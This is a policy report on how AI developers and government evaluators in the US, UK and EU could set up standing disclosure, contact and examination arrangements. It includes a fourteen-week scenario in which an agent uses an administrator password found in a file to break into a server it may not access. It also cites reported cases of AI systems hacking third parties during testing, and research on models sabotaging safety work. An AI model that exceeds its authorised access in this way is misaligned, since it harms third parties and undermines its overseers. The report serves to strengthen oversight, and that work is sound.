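# Standing disclosure and access arrangements between AI developers and government evaluators

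## What government evaluators examine and why a single test before release is not enough

A government evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also tests the safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those capabilities. Developers hold nearly everything these tests require, including versions of their models that nobody outside the company has seen, so most testing so far has depended on what a developer agreed to share, often for one model shortly before its release. A standing arrangement is a continuing agreement or legal duty, so the two sides do not have to negotiate again for each model.

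The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to its NIST web page, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to share a model.

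Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading systems before release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. It has no power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. It has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

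### Levels of access

How much evaluators can learn about a model depends partly on their access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three grades. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers, or lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the whole model to them. The paper treats information about the model and time to work on it as separate factors.

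The weakest access in practice is the public interface, the same chat window or programming interface that customers use. An evaluator can use it to learn how the product treats an ordinary user and whether known tricks get past the refusals, but learns much less about what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have helped. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of queries may keep results from reaching statistical significance. And if the public can already use the model, people are already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds.

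A reduced-safeguard model is a version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. An evaluator can give the same dangerous request to this version and to the finished product to distinguish what the model can do from how well its safeguards work. Developers "frequently" supply such versions to CAISI, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

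An evaluator can try only a limited number of prompts in this kind of test, and a run of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90). Results also depend on the evaluator's budget and skill in drawing out a capability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheaper tests may lead people to underestimate a model. A low score is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model is harmless.

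Evaluators also examine the model's visible reasoning, which is the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and the logs of what it did. These can help them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to do it or performs below its ability. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it had versions with reduced safeguards and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI found over a dozen vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually produced its answer, and the logs cover only the runs that the developer recorded and shared.

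With access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, an evaluator can trace the model's internal activity and retrain the model to see whether a dormant skill appears. The evaluator can also read the probability the model gives to each possible next word (as some grey-box arrangements also allow), whereas a black-box tester would have to sample thousands of answers. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods helped to uncover capabilities that prompting had missed. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator work on site or through a special interface. This level of access still carries the greatest risk of a leak, which is the main reason developers have to resist it. The weights also contain no information about other models or about what happened when staff used this one.

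To interpret test results, an evaluator needs access to internal documents and staff. Full reports of the company's own tests can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and staff can explain what the reports leave out. But an evaluator who has the documents but no access to the model must rely on the company's account. Charnock and colleagues conclude that one kind of access cannot replace another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, is very hard to find without examining the model's internals, even with the full training data.

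The term "white-box" is used inconsistently enough to cause trouble in a contract. Charnock and colleagues use it to describe access to the model and put documents on a separate scale. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses it for a bundle that includes training data and development documentation. A developer could therefore promise white-box access in Charnock and colleagues' sense and still withhold every document.

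### One model from training to its successor

Suppose a developer begins training a model in January, and by March the half-trained model can break into systems that its predecessor could not. A test timed to the release would detect this capability months after it appeared. In the meantime, someone could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it. Outside evaluators can sometimes test a model before release. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints, saved versions from various points in training, among the things a developer can share, and by May 2026 CAISI had tested some unreleased models. But evaluators can test a checkpoint only if the developer offers it. Even the EU's legal definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

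In April the company's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, and the model may now have company credentials and long unattended runs that no customer would give it. One night an agent built on the model leaves its test environment and reaches an outside server. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions disclosures of similar real incidents, in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in British safeguards.

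An outside evaluator can simulate how a developer uses a model internally. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. That result is useful evidence about how the models tend to behave, but it cannot replace a record of what a model did on the company's real systems.

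A government test before release may be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run those that failed. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version too different from the one tested.

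The June test still has value. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations, and developers have repaired flaws as a result. But the findings go out of date quickly. Much of what protects users is separate software around the model, such as filters on prompts and answers, which a company can alter without changing the model. When CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attacker, under certain conditions, to control a user's session remotely, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. A company could presumably loosen a safeguard just as quickly. If the developer releases its model in July and in September relaxes a filter that annoys paying customers, the June results no longer describe the product in use. New tools can also make the results outdated, since the software that turns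 a model into an agent can change its performance considerably.

A test before release covers only the version tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, and that it released findings six days after the announcement. Mythos 5.1 went to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says AISI had not received that version for testing before release. Without that access, AISI could only estimate how far its results from the earlier model applied to the new one.

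### Information asymmetry

More frequent tests would catch some of this, and CAISI's agreements already provide for assessments after release. But an evaluator has to know that something has changed before it can decide to look, and skill at testing does not remove the developer's advantage here. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one side of a dealing knows things that matter to the other. The developer knows which models exist, which tests failed and which incidents occurred, while the agency has only what the developer has told it and what its own tests have found. The agency therefore cannot ask about the March checkpoint or the April escape if it has heard of neither.

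Taylor, who established CAISI, describes a related problem he calls "verification asymmetry": AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. He wants public, standardised testing tools. These would make each examination more reliable, but an agency can use them only on models it knows about.

Limited disclosure may leave outsiders knowing little more than before. Charnock and colleagues describe an attestation from OpenAI to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. From this alone, an outsider learns that OpenAI sees no conflict, but not what it measured or how. The same paper warns of developers that report only results with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

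Legal power does not solve the problem either. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Act's provision on evaluations, requires a request for access to state its purpose and reasons. The AI Office therefore needs a reason before it can request access, and the best evidence for one is often in the developer's files.

### Disclosure, contacts and the right to examine

A standing arrangement addresses this gap with three elements. The first is continuous disclosure, which requires the developer to report material events as they happen, at any stage of a model's life, without being asked. Material events are those specified in the arrangement, such as a crossed capability threshold, a serious incident or a change in safeguards.

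A point of contact is a named person or office on either side with the authority to give, receive and escalate information. CAISI's mandate already makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. For companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, a practice borrowed from outside assessments in other industries.

Retained discretion to examine is the agency's right to open its own examination whatever the developer has disclosed.

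If disclosure were the only element in place during the April escape, the developer would report that an agent had made some unexpected network connections and that engineers had fixed the cause. The report would go to a general inbox. Nobody at the agency would have the job of judging it, and nobody at the company would have the authority to release the logs. Without the right to look for itself, the agency would have to rely on the company's description.

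If the arrangement provides only for contacts, the company's representative has no duty to mention the escape, and her manager may prefer that she didn't. Even if she and her government counterpart are both capable and speak every fortnight, she can answer a question about how testing is going by saying it is going well, without disclosing the escape.

If the agency has only the discretion to open examinations, it can open one at any time, but in April it has no reason to pick this company or this model. Even if it picks the right one, its request could take weeks to reach someone with the authority to answer it.

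With all three in place, the report within days reaches a person who understands it, she gets the logs from a counterpart who can release them, and the agency reruns the agent under the same conditions to see whether the repair works. The right to examine also discourages the company from writing a bland report, because the agency may later compare it with the logs. That pressure is weaker on a company that has reported nothing and thinks no one is likely to look in the right place.

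## How disclosure, contacts and the right to examine are written into an agreement

A standing arrangement needs clauses on disclosure, contacts and the right to examine that are precise enough for both sides to tell when someone has broken one. The published agreements between developers and governments offer little wording to copy. Britain has signed memoranda with at least three developers, mainly through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that AISI belongs to. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and promises "enhanced technical information exchange". It does not list events that the company must report, name working contacts or grant a right to examine. It runs for 36 months and is not legally binding.

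The other memoranda contain even less on disclosure. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues a research collaboration with AISI and has no disclosure clause. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI and Japan's AI Safety Institute agreed to exchange views and share insights on evaluation methods, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). Anthropic (2026) has committed to sharing its findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute. This comes closest to a duty to disclose, although the announcement sets no deadline for treating a worrying result as a finding to be shared.

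CAISI's agreements with American developers may have firmer terms, but outsiders cannot check them. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not include their text, and iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reported a month later that the details had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

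The closest thing to a public American template is the contract for NIST's AI Consortium, a research group open to any organisation that NIST approves. Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard federal contract for joint research. It is not an evaluation agreement, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* require members to state, whenever they describe the consortium in public, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under it. The FAQs still show how a federal agency handles named staff, signatures and publicity. A drafter has to write the other terms from scratch or borrow them from outside AI, for instance from the US tax authority's programme for large companies, which combines disclosure, contacts and the right to examine.

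### Which events the developer must report

An agreement can define material events with a list of fixed triggers, or it can impose a general duty to report anything significant. A fixed trigger might read: "The developer shall report any checkpoint that completes at least half the tasks in the agreed cyber test set." Both sides can tell whether that has happened, provided someone runs the test. A developer that tests for cyber skills only once, at the end of training, has nothing to report until then. The clause therefore needs a testing schedule, such as every four weeks and before anyone uses the model internally. It should also set a minimum effort for each test, because a capable model can score below the threshold if the tester makes little effort to draw out its skills.

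The American framework makes this harder because, under the June order, agencies use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with strong cyber skills to expect to approach the government to find out whether their models qualify. A developer can't be expected to report that its model has reached a threshold it doesn't know. The secrecy is presumably useful, since a published test would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and let developers train their models for the test. The developer could instead report its model's raw scores on tests that both sides know, and the agency could decide in private whether they reach the threshold.

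A general duty covers events that nobody thought to list. It might require the developer to report "any fact that a competent evaluator would want to know when deciding whether to open an examination". US securities law uses a similar test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. But the developer has to make this judgement, often under pressure. Its lawyers may decide that an odd result isn't significant yet, or an overcautious developer may send forty reports a month, so many that the evaluator misses the important one.

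Fixed triggers have the opposite weakness, because a developer can keep exactly to the list while something new and alarming happens outside it. An agreement probably needs both, with a list that the two sides can revise by exchange of letters. A workable starting list might be:

- a score at or above an agreed threshold, on any checkpoint;
- the first use of a model on the company's own systems, and any later increase in its permissions;
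- an incident in which a model acts outside its authorised limits, or in which someone steals or misuses it;
- the loosening of a safeguard that the agency has tested;
- the use of a model for a substantial share of the work on its successor.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Google DeepMind memorandum touches on the same subject, since its information exchange covers "indicators of accelerating AI progress". "Indicators" is a broad term, so a drafter would have to pick something countable, such as the share of code changes that a model writes or the number of research tasks it finishes without human help, and specify who does the counting.

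### Deadlines, corrections and the officer's certificate

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters at least as much as how long it is. Under a duty to report "within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred", a company could spend three weeks making that determination before the 72 hours begin. A tighter clause starts the period when any employee first has good reason to suspect an incident. The first notice will then contain little detail, so the agreement should require it to state only which model was involved, what it did, and whether it is still running. A full report can follow 15 business days later. Legislatures also have to choose a starting point when they write deadlines into statute.

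Developers can take longer to report other events than incidents, but at least one kind of change requires advance notice. A developer should give notice before it loosens a safeguard, except for emergency repairs, because notice given afterward is of limited use once customers have the weaker version.

Periodic reports pick up slow changes that never set off a trigger. For example, a model's permissions may grow a little each week without any single step looking material. A monthly report could list every model in training or internal use, with its latest test scores, near misses and changes to filters. This list is perhaps the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it tells the agency which models to ask about. The developer should file a report even when it has no events to disclose. If an unreported event later comes to light, a signed "no events this month" is a false statement,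 whereas a developer that had filed nothing could argue that it had no duty to report.

The agreement should distinguish between correcting errors and updating reports that have gone out of date. Suppose a company reports that a checkpoint solved 20% of the cyber tasks. If it then fixes a fault in its testing software and gets 45%, the report was wrong when the company made it. If the score instead rises to 45% after another month of training, the report was right at the time but needs updating. A clause that requires the developer to "correct inaccurate statements" covers the first case but arguably not the second. A good agreement covers both and treats prompt corrections leniently so that engineers aren't afraid to look for errors.

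A senior officer then certifies that the report is complete, usually by stating that they know of no omission "after reasonable inquiry". An officer could interpret that wording loosely and sign without asking anyone, so the clause should specify the inquiry. For example, the heads of research, security and safety could each confirm in writing that they have reported every listed event, and the company could keep their answers for the agency to inspect. The officer must also be senior enough to get honest replies. NIST requires whoever signs a consortium CRADA to have the authority to bind the organisation legally, and a similar requirement would suit the certificate.

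Under a non-binding memorandum, the signatory of a false certificate risks little beyond reputation. Penalties would strengthen the deterrent, and evidence independent of the officer's word would also help. OpenAI's June 2026 strategy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits and whistleblower protection alongside mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The paper proposes these as national law, but a company could adopt parts of them by contract, for example by promising not to enforce its staff's non-disclosure terms against anyone who tells the agency that a certificate is wrong.

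### Contacts who can answer

The contact named in an agreement needs authority to release information, and the agreement should say how much. If the clause gives only a name and an email address, evaluators can send requests but the contact has no authority to answer them. One approach is to clear categories of information in advance. The contact may release incident logs and test results on her own decision, but needs the security chief's consent for anything that reveals how the model works and the chief executive's for the weights. Without such a list, every request goes to the legal department, which has good reasons to review it slowly.

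Both sides need deputies with the same authority as the main contacts, who may be away when an incident happens. They also need an encrypted channel that both have tested before the first emergency. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, so at least one company contact and one deputy may need security clearances, which can take months to get. If a question goes unanswered for a set period, perhaps 24 hours in an active incident and five business days otherwise, it should pass automatically to a named executive and the head of the agency. This should be automatic because a junior official may hesitate to go over the head of someone she has to keep working with.

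A shared log records who told whom what, and when. It protects the developer as much as the agency, because a company that reported an event on time can use the log to prove it. The log should cover phone calls as well as documents, since people tend to discuss awkward matters by phone.

NIST's consortium rules show how a contact list can cause delays. Each organisation's CRADA must name every participant, including people who help only informally or briefly and those who never deal with NIST. A new team member cannot participate until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them, and in July 2026 NIST was telling members that it would issue such amendments only after finishing its current round of paperwork. This is a nuisance for a research consortium, but a similar rule in an evaluation agreement could prevent the one engineer who understands an overnight incident from talking to the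 agency for weeks. The agreement can avoid this by listing roles as well as names, and by letting any employee with direct knowledge of an incident speak to the agency immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards.

A contact can also filter the information they pass on. Companies tend to assign government relations to policy or legal teams, which are skilled at careful wording. An engineer may write that the agent "found admin credentials in a config file and used them on the billing server", while the notice that reaches the agency mentions only "unexpected access to an internal resource". The notice is accurate but omits the credentials and the billing server. A simple remedy is to attach the engineer's original note, unedited except for personal data. The agency's technical staff should also have the right to call the engineers without going through the contact. On the government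 side, an official whose standing depends on good relations with a company may soften bad news before it reaches the people who would act on it. Sending a copy of each notice to a second office would limit that.

In the United States, it is uncertain which agency a developer should deal with. CAISI is formally the primary contact, but the June order directs the Treasury, Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, among others, to secure agreements with developers, iTnews reports. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, has taken a key role in the new testing programme. A developer with several government contacts can unintentionally give each of them only part of the information, so the agreement should name one office that receives every notice.

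### What the agency may examine, and when

An agency can examine for cause, at random or on a schedule. For-cause examinations direct scarce staff time to where something looks wrong, but they depend on a sign of trouble, and most signs come from the developer's own reports. Scheduled examinations let both sides prepare, which improves the technical work but also gives the developer time to tidy up. Random examinations are the only kind that worries a developer with a clean record, but many visits are wasted on weeks when nothing happened. An agreement that permits all three leaves the choice to the agency. It should state expressly that a random examination needs no reason, so that the first one doesn't begin with an argument about whether the agency has grounds.

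The clause must also list what evaluators may examine. The phrase "priority technical access to its frontier models" in the Google DeepMind memorandum does not specify whether a half-trained checkpoint counts as a frontier model, whether AISI gets a model with reduced safeguards, or over whom AISI has priority. It also does not cover records or staff. NIST's description of CAISI's agreements does not mention logs or interviews either, though these may matter more than the model in a cyber incident. A fuller clause would cover all checkpoints and all models in internal use, with logs of what they did. It would also cover the company's own test results and incident tickets, and private interviews with staff, without a manager present.

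Notice periods should differ by type of evidence. Setting up a reduced-safeguard model on secure hardware may take a week, while freezing the logs takes minutes. A sensible clause therefore requires the developer to preserve all relevant records as soon as the agency calls, open them to examiners within 24 hours, and supply the model within five business days. Only the preservation step is strictly unannounced, and it needs to be because records can be deleted almost immediately.

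The terms on refusal are the hardest part of a voluntary arrangement to draft. The June order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. An American agency therefore can't rely on the order to delay a release when a company refuses access. The company could presumably promise to delay a release while an examination is open. Without that promise, the agreement can make refusal slow and visible. It can require the developer to give written reasons within two days, signed by an executive, and to offer an alternative, such as letting examiners read the files on its premises. If the two sides still disagree, the agency enters the refusal in a register that other listed agencies can read. These terms can't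 compel access, but a company may hesitate to put a weak excuse in writing.

### Confidentiality, use of findings and exit

A developer will disclose little until it knows where the information may go. The June order offers access "subject to appropriate" protections and lists "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The list is a decent outline for the agreement's clauses, but what those clauses require depends on what the parties take "appropriate" to mean.

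Confidentiality terms work better when they vary with the kind of information. Weights and training methods should get the strictest handling, perhaps with no copies outside the company. The facts of an incident need a looser rule, because the agency may have to warn a third party whose server the model attacked. The agreement should give the agency the right to issue such warnings in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate it during the attack. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act also applies to information the agency holds. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the developer should mark such material when handing it over.

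Both sides have intellectual property to protect. The developer wants an assurance that the agency will not copy its methods or pass them to a rival. The agency needs to protect its test questions, because a model trained on them will score well and the result will be meaningless. The agreement should bar the developer from training on these questions, or on the agency's record of successful attacks, except to repair the flaws found. Even with that limit, a model trained against one set of attacks may look safer on the next test than it is, so the agency needs to withhold some questions.

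Joint research and evaluation belong in separate documents because they need different publication rules. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research memorandum that provides for shared access to data and ideas and for joint publications. Those terms suit a study of how to monitor a model's reasoning, but publishing an evaluation jointly would give the company a say over the verdict on its own product.

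Consortium members may describe their role only in a fixed paragraph written by NIST, and they must send any opinion piece to NIST for clearance. An evaluation agreement could apply the same rule to developers, to stop them from advertising a model as government-approved. It should not restrict the agency in the same way. The developer should get a short period, perhaps ten business days, to point out trade secrets in a draft report, with no power to change the conclusions. A right to publish may also be too weak on its own, because it doesn't require the agency to publish anything. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. A clause could require the agency to publish at least a summary within 90 days of each examination, so that failing to do so would breach the agreement.

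Limits on use also have to cover the rest of government. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. A developer that reports a new way of breaking into computers may reasonably wonder what the NSA will do with it. The Decoder cites the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as a sign that the government will apply pressure to secure AI advantages. Developers may have a similar worry about purchasing, which the Google DeepMind memorandum addresses by providing that participation will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes. Other agreements could copy that sentence almost unchanged. A sharing clause can list the agencies that may receive information and the purposes they may use it for, and require a record each time an agency passes it on. A total ban on use by law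 enforcement would be unrealistic, and probably undesirable if the developer has broken the law.

The order also lets developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners", which get a model before the public does. Latham & Watkins point out that the order does not define the term. Any agreement that mentions trusted partners should define them and state whether they see the agency's findings as well as the model.

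Exit clauses matter most after a serious incident, when a developer under a non-binding memorandum could otherwise leave the same day without explanation. The agreement should require 90 days' notice, and some duties should continue after it ends. The developer would still report incidents involving any model it trained during the term, and would preserve the logs of examinations already open. The agency would remain bound by confidentiality and would announce the departure publicly, so that nobody assumes it still has access. Governments also change terms. NIST says that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. A developer that disclosed material under the old terms will want those terms to keep protecting that material.

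### A fourteen-week example

Suppose a developer starts training a model on Monday 4 January 2027. In week 3, on 19 January, a checkpoint solves 55% of the agreed cyber tasks, above the 50% threshold. Staff begin using the model to run experiments. In week 7, on the night of 18 February, an agent built on the model finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to enter a server it has no permission to access. Engineers notice at nine the next morning and cancel the password. The company releases the model in week 14, on 6 April.

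If the agreement only provides for a test before release, the agency gets the model on Monday 8 March, slightly less than 30 days before release, the maximum under the American framework. (An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public, which would have moved access to 6 January, when there was little of the model to test.) The agency's evaluators measure the cyber skill well, possibly better than the company did, but they don't have results until 22 March, 62 days after the model crossed the threshold. No one tells them about the break-in. They might find the same behaviour if one of their tests happens to leave a password where the model can find it, but they have no reason to build that test.

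If the agreement also requires continuous disclosure, with five business days to report a crossed threshold and 72 hours to report an incident, the agency learns of the cyber score by 26 January, 41 days before it would otherwise have received the model. It can ask straight away who is using the checkpoint and with what permissions, and a good answer might prevent the February break-in. If the break-in still happens, the agency receives a first notice by 9 a.m. on Monday 22 February and the full report by 12 March. The report describes one intrusion and a cancelled password, and an officer certifies it in good faith. She doesn't know that the agent had tried two other servers on 9 and 11 February, because the engineers on duty filed those attempts as software bugs.

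If the agreement also allows unannounced examinations, the agency telephones the company on Wednesday 24 February and has it freeze its logs. Examiners start reading the logs the next day and find the two earlier attempts. On 3 March they receive the checkpoint and rerun the agent under the original conditions, with the old password cancelled. By 10 March they have seen it find and use a different password in 3 of 20 runs. Cancelling one password therefore did not fix the problem, and the company has 27 days before release to find a better fix.

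| Arrangement | When the agency learns of the cyber skill | What it learns of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release only | 22 March | Nothing, unless a test happens to reproduce it |
| Continuous disclosure | 26 January | The company's account, from 22 February |
| Disclosure with an unannounced examination | 26 January | The company's account from 22 February, the earlier attempts by 25 February and the failed repair by 10 March |

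The examination in this example was easier than it might have been, because the agency knew from the incident notice where to look. Without the notice, the agency would have had to rely on random visits. If it made six a year among five developers, each visit would have about a 2.6% chance of falling on this company in the 47 days between the break-in and the release (1/5 × 47/365). The chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 14%. Even an examiner who arrived in that period would have to find one night's entries in seven weeks of logs, without knowing there was anything to find.

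## The case for voluntary arrangements built on trust

The examiners in the fourteen-week example knew where to look because the company had already reported the break-in. Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that an agency will always depend on the developer in this way for most of its knowledge, so an arrangement should above all make developers willing to talk. They favour a trust-based arrangement, in which the agency relies mainly on the developer's own reports and the developer can withdraw without legal penalty.

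The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June executive order, calls on government to "partner with innovators – not stifle them". It contrasts this with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. When the British government set up AISI, it said the institute would not be a regulator. NIST makes a more practical case, describing CAISI's agreements as a way to share information and drive "voluntary product improvements".

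One argument for voluntary arrangements is that the threat of punishment changes who handles bad news inside a company. An engineer who sees an AI agent open a connection it shouldn't have can write to a friendly evaluator the same afternoon. If that message could become evidence for a fine, the company's lawyers will want to read it first and will probably advise waiting until the facts are clear. The evaluator then gets a more careful report several weeks later, when the company may have already changed the model.

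This is plausible, but the American scheme provides only part of the protection the argument assumes. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and it offers no leniency to a developer that reports its own model's break-in. An accident probably wouldn't meet the intent requirement in the main computer-crime statute, but a cautious lawyer could still delay the report while checking. The companies the model attacked could also sue, and a voluntary agreement with an agency can't stop them.

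Evaluators also need help from the developer's engineers, who usually know best which supporting software, settings and instructions draw out a model's full ability. CAISSI has $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, so it could hardly rebuild a frontier developer's testing systems. A resentful developer could comply with a legal demand for access but hand over a model without the software that makes it an effective agent. The evaluator would then measure a weaker system than the one the company uses, and might not notice.

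Supporters also say that two parties can change an agreement much faster than a legislature can change a statute. NIST says it drafted the May 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or specifying who should investigate one, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting. If evaluators discover a new kind of dangerous behaviour, they and a willing developer could add it to the reporting list within a week. But a government can loosen the terms just as quickly, without a public vote.

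### Responsive regulation

The standard argument for starting with trust comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They observe that companies have mixed motives. Some managers follow rules because they think it right, others only when breaking them costs more than complying, and the same company may behave either way at different times. An agency that punishes everyone antagonises the willing companies, which then do only what the rules strictly require, while an agency that only persuades lets the unwilling ones take advantage of it.

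Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose a pyramid of measures. The agency begins at the wide base with advice and persuasion, which it hopes will settle most cases. If a company doesn't respond, the agency moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or loss of the company's licence. Once the company fixes the problem, the agency moves back down. The agency seldom needs the upper steps, but the company has to believe they exist.

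The logic is that of a repeated game, in which each side's behaviour today affects how the other treats it later. Suppose that hiding an incident saves a developer $6 million in delays, and that good relations with the agency are worth $1 million a month to it. If the agency is certain to find out and would then withdraw its cooperation for a year, hiding the incident costs the developer $12 million, so reporting it is better. If the chance of discovery is only one in four, the expected cost falls to $3 million and hiding the incident is better for the developer. With these figures, the agency needs a better than even chance of finding out, or a heavier sanction, to make reporting the better choice. A right to examine raises the chance of discovery, and the upper steps of the pyramid provide the heavier sanction.

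The theory therefore supports only part of the voluntary position. It gives good reasons to begin with persuasion, but CAISI cannot itself escalate when persuasion fails. A developer that refuses CAISI mainly risks losing the government's goodwill. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). That goodwill may matter a lot to a company that sells to federal agencies, but no published document specifies how much of it a developer would lose by refusing.

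The government has severe measures outside the voluntary scheme. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The American enforcement pyramid thus seems to have very little between its voluntary base and its severe peak. Ayres and Braithwaite warned against this because an agency with only a drastic sanction will often judge it too severe for the offence, and companies can count on that. Export controls might well stop the release of a dangerous model, but they would be far out of proportion to a breach such as filing an incident report four days late.

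Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the information the agency sees, because officials who work closely with an industry may come to share its outlook. The unpublished American framework has no visible provision for this.

### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The AI Safety Institute signed the first two American agreements, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they gave the institute a framework for receiving each company's major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also research how to test for risks and reduce them, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart.

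NIST presented these memoranda as building on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The testing relationship continued anyway. This is fairly good evidence for the voluntary approach, because an arrangement that rested only on the order would have lost its basis. Both companies evidently still saw some benefit in the tests, or at least some risk in stopping them.

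In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had renegotiated their agreements to match the new administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta is not among the five, although it later signed the White House accord.

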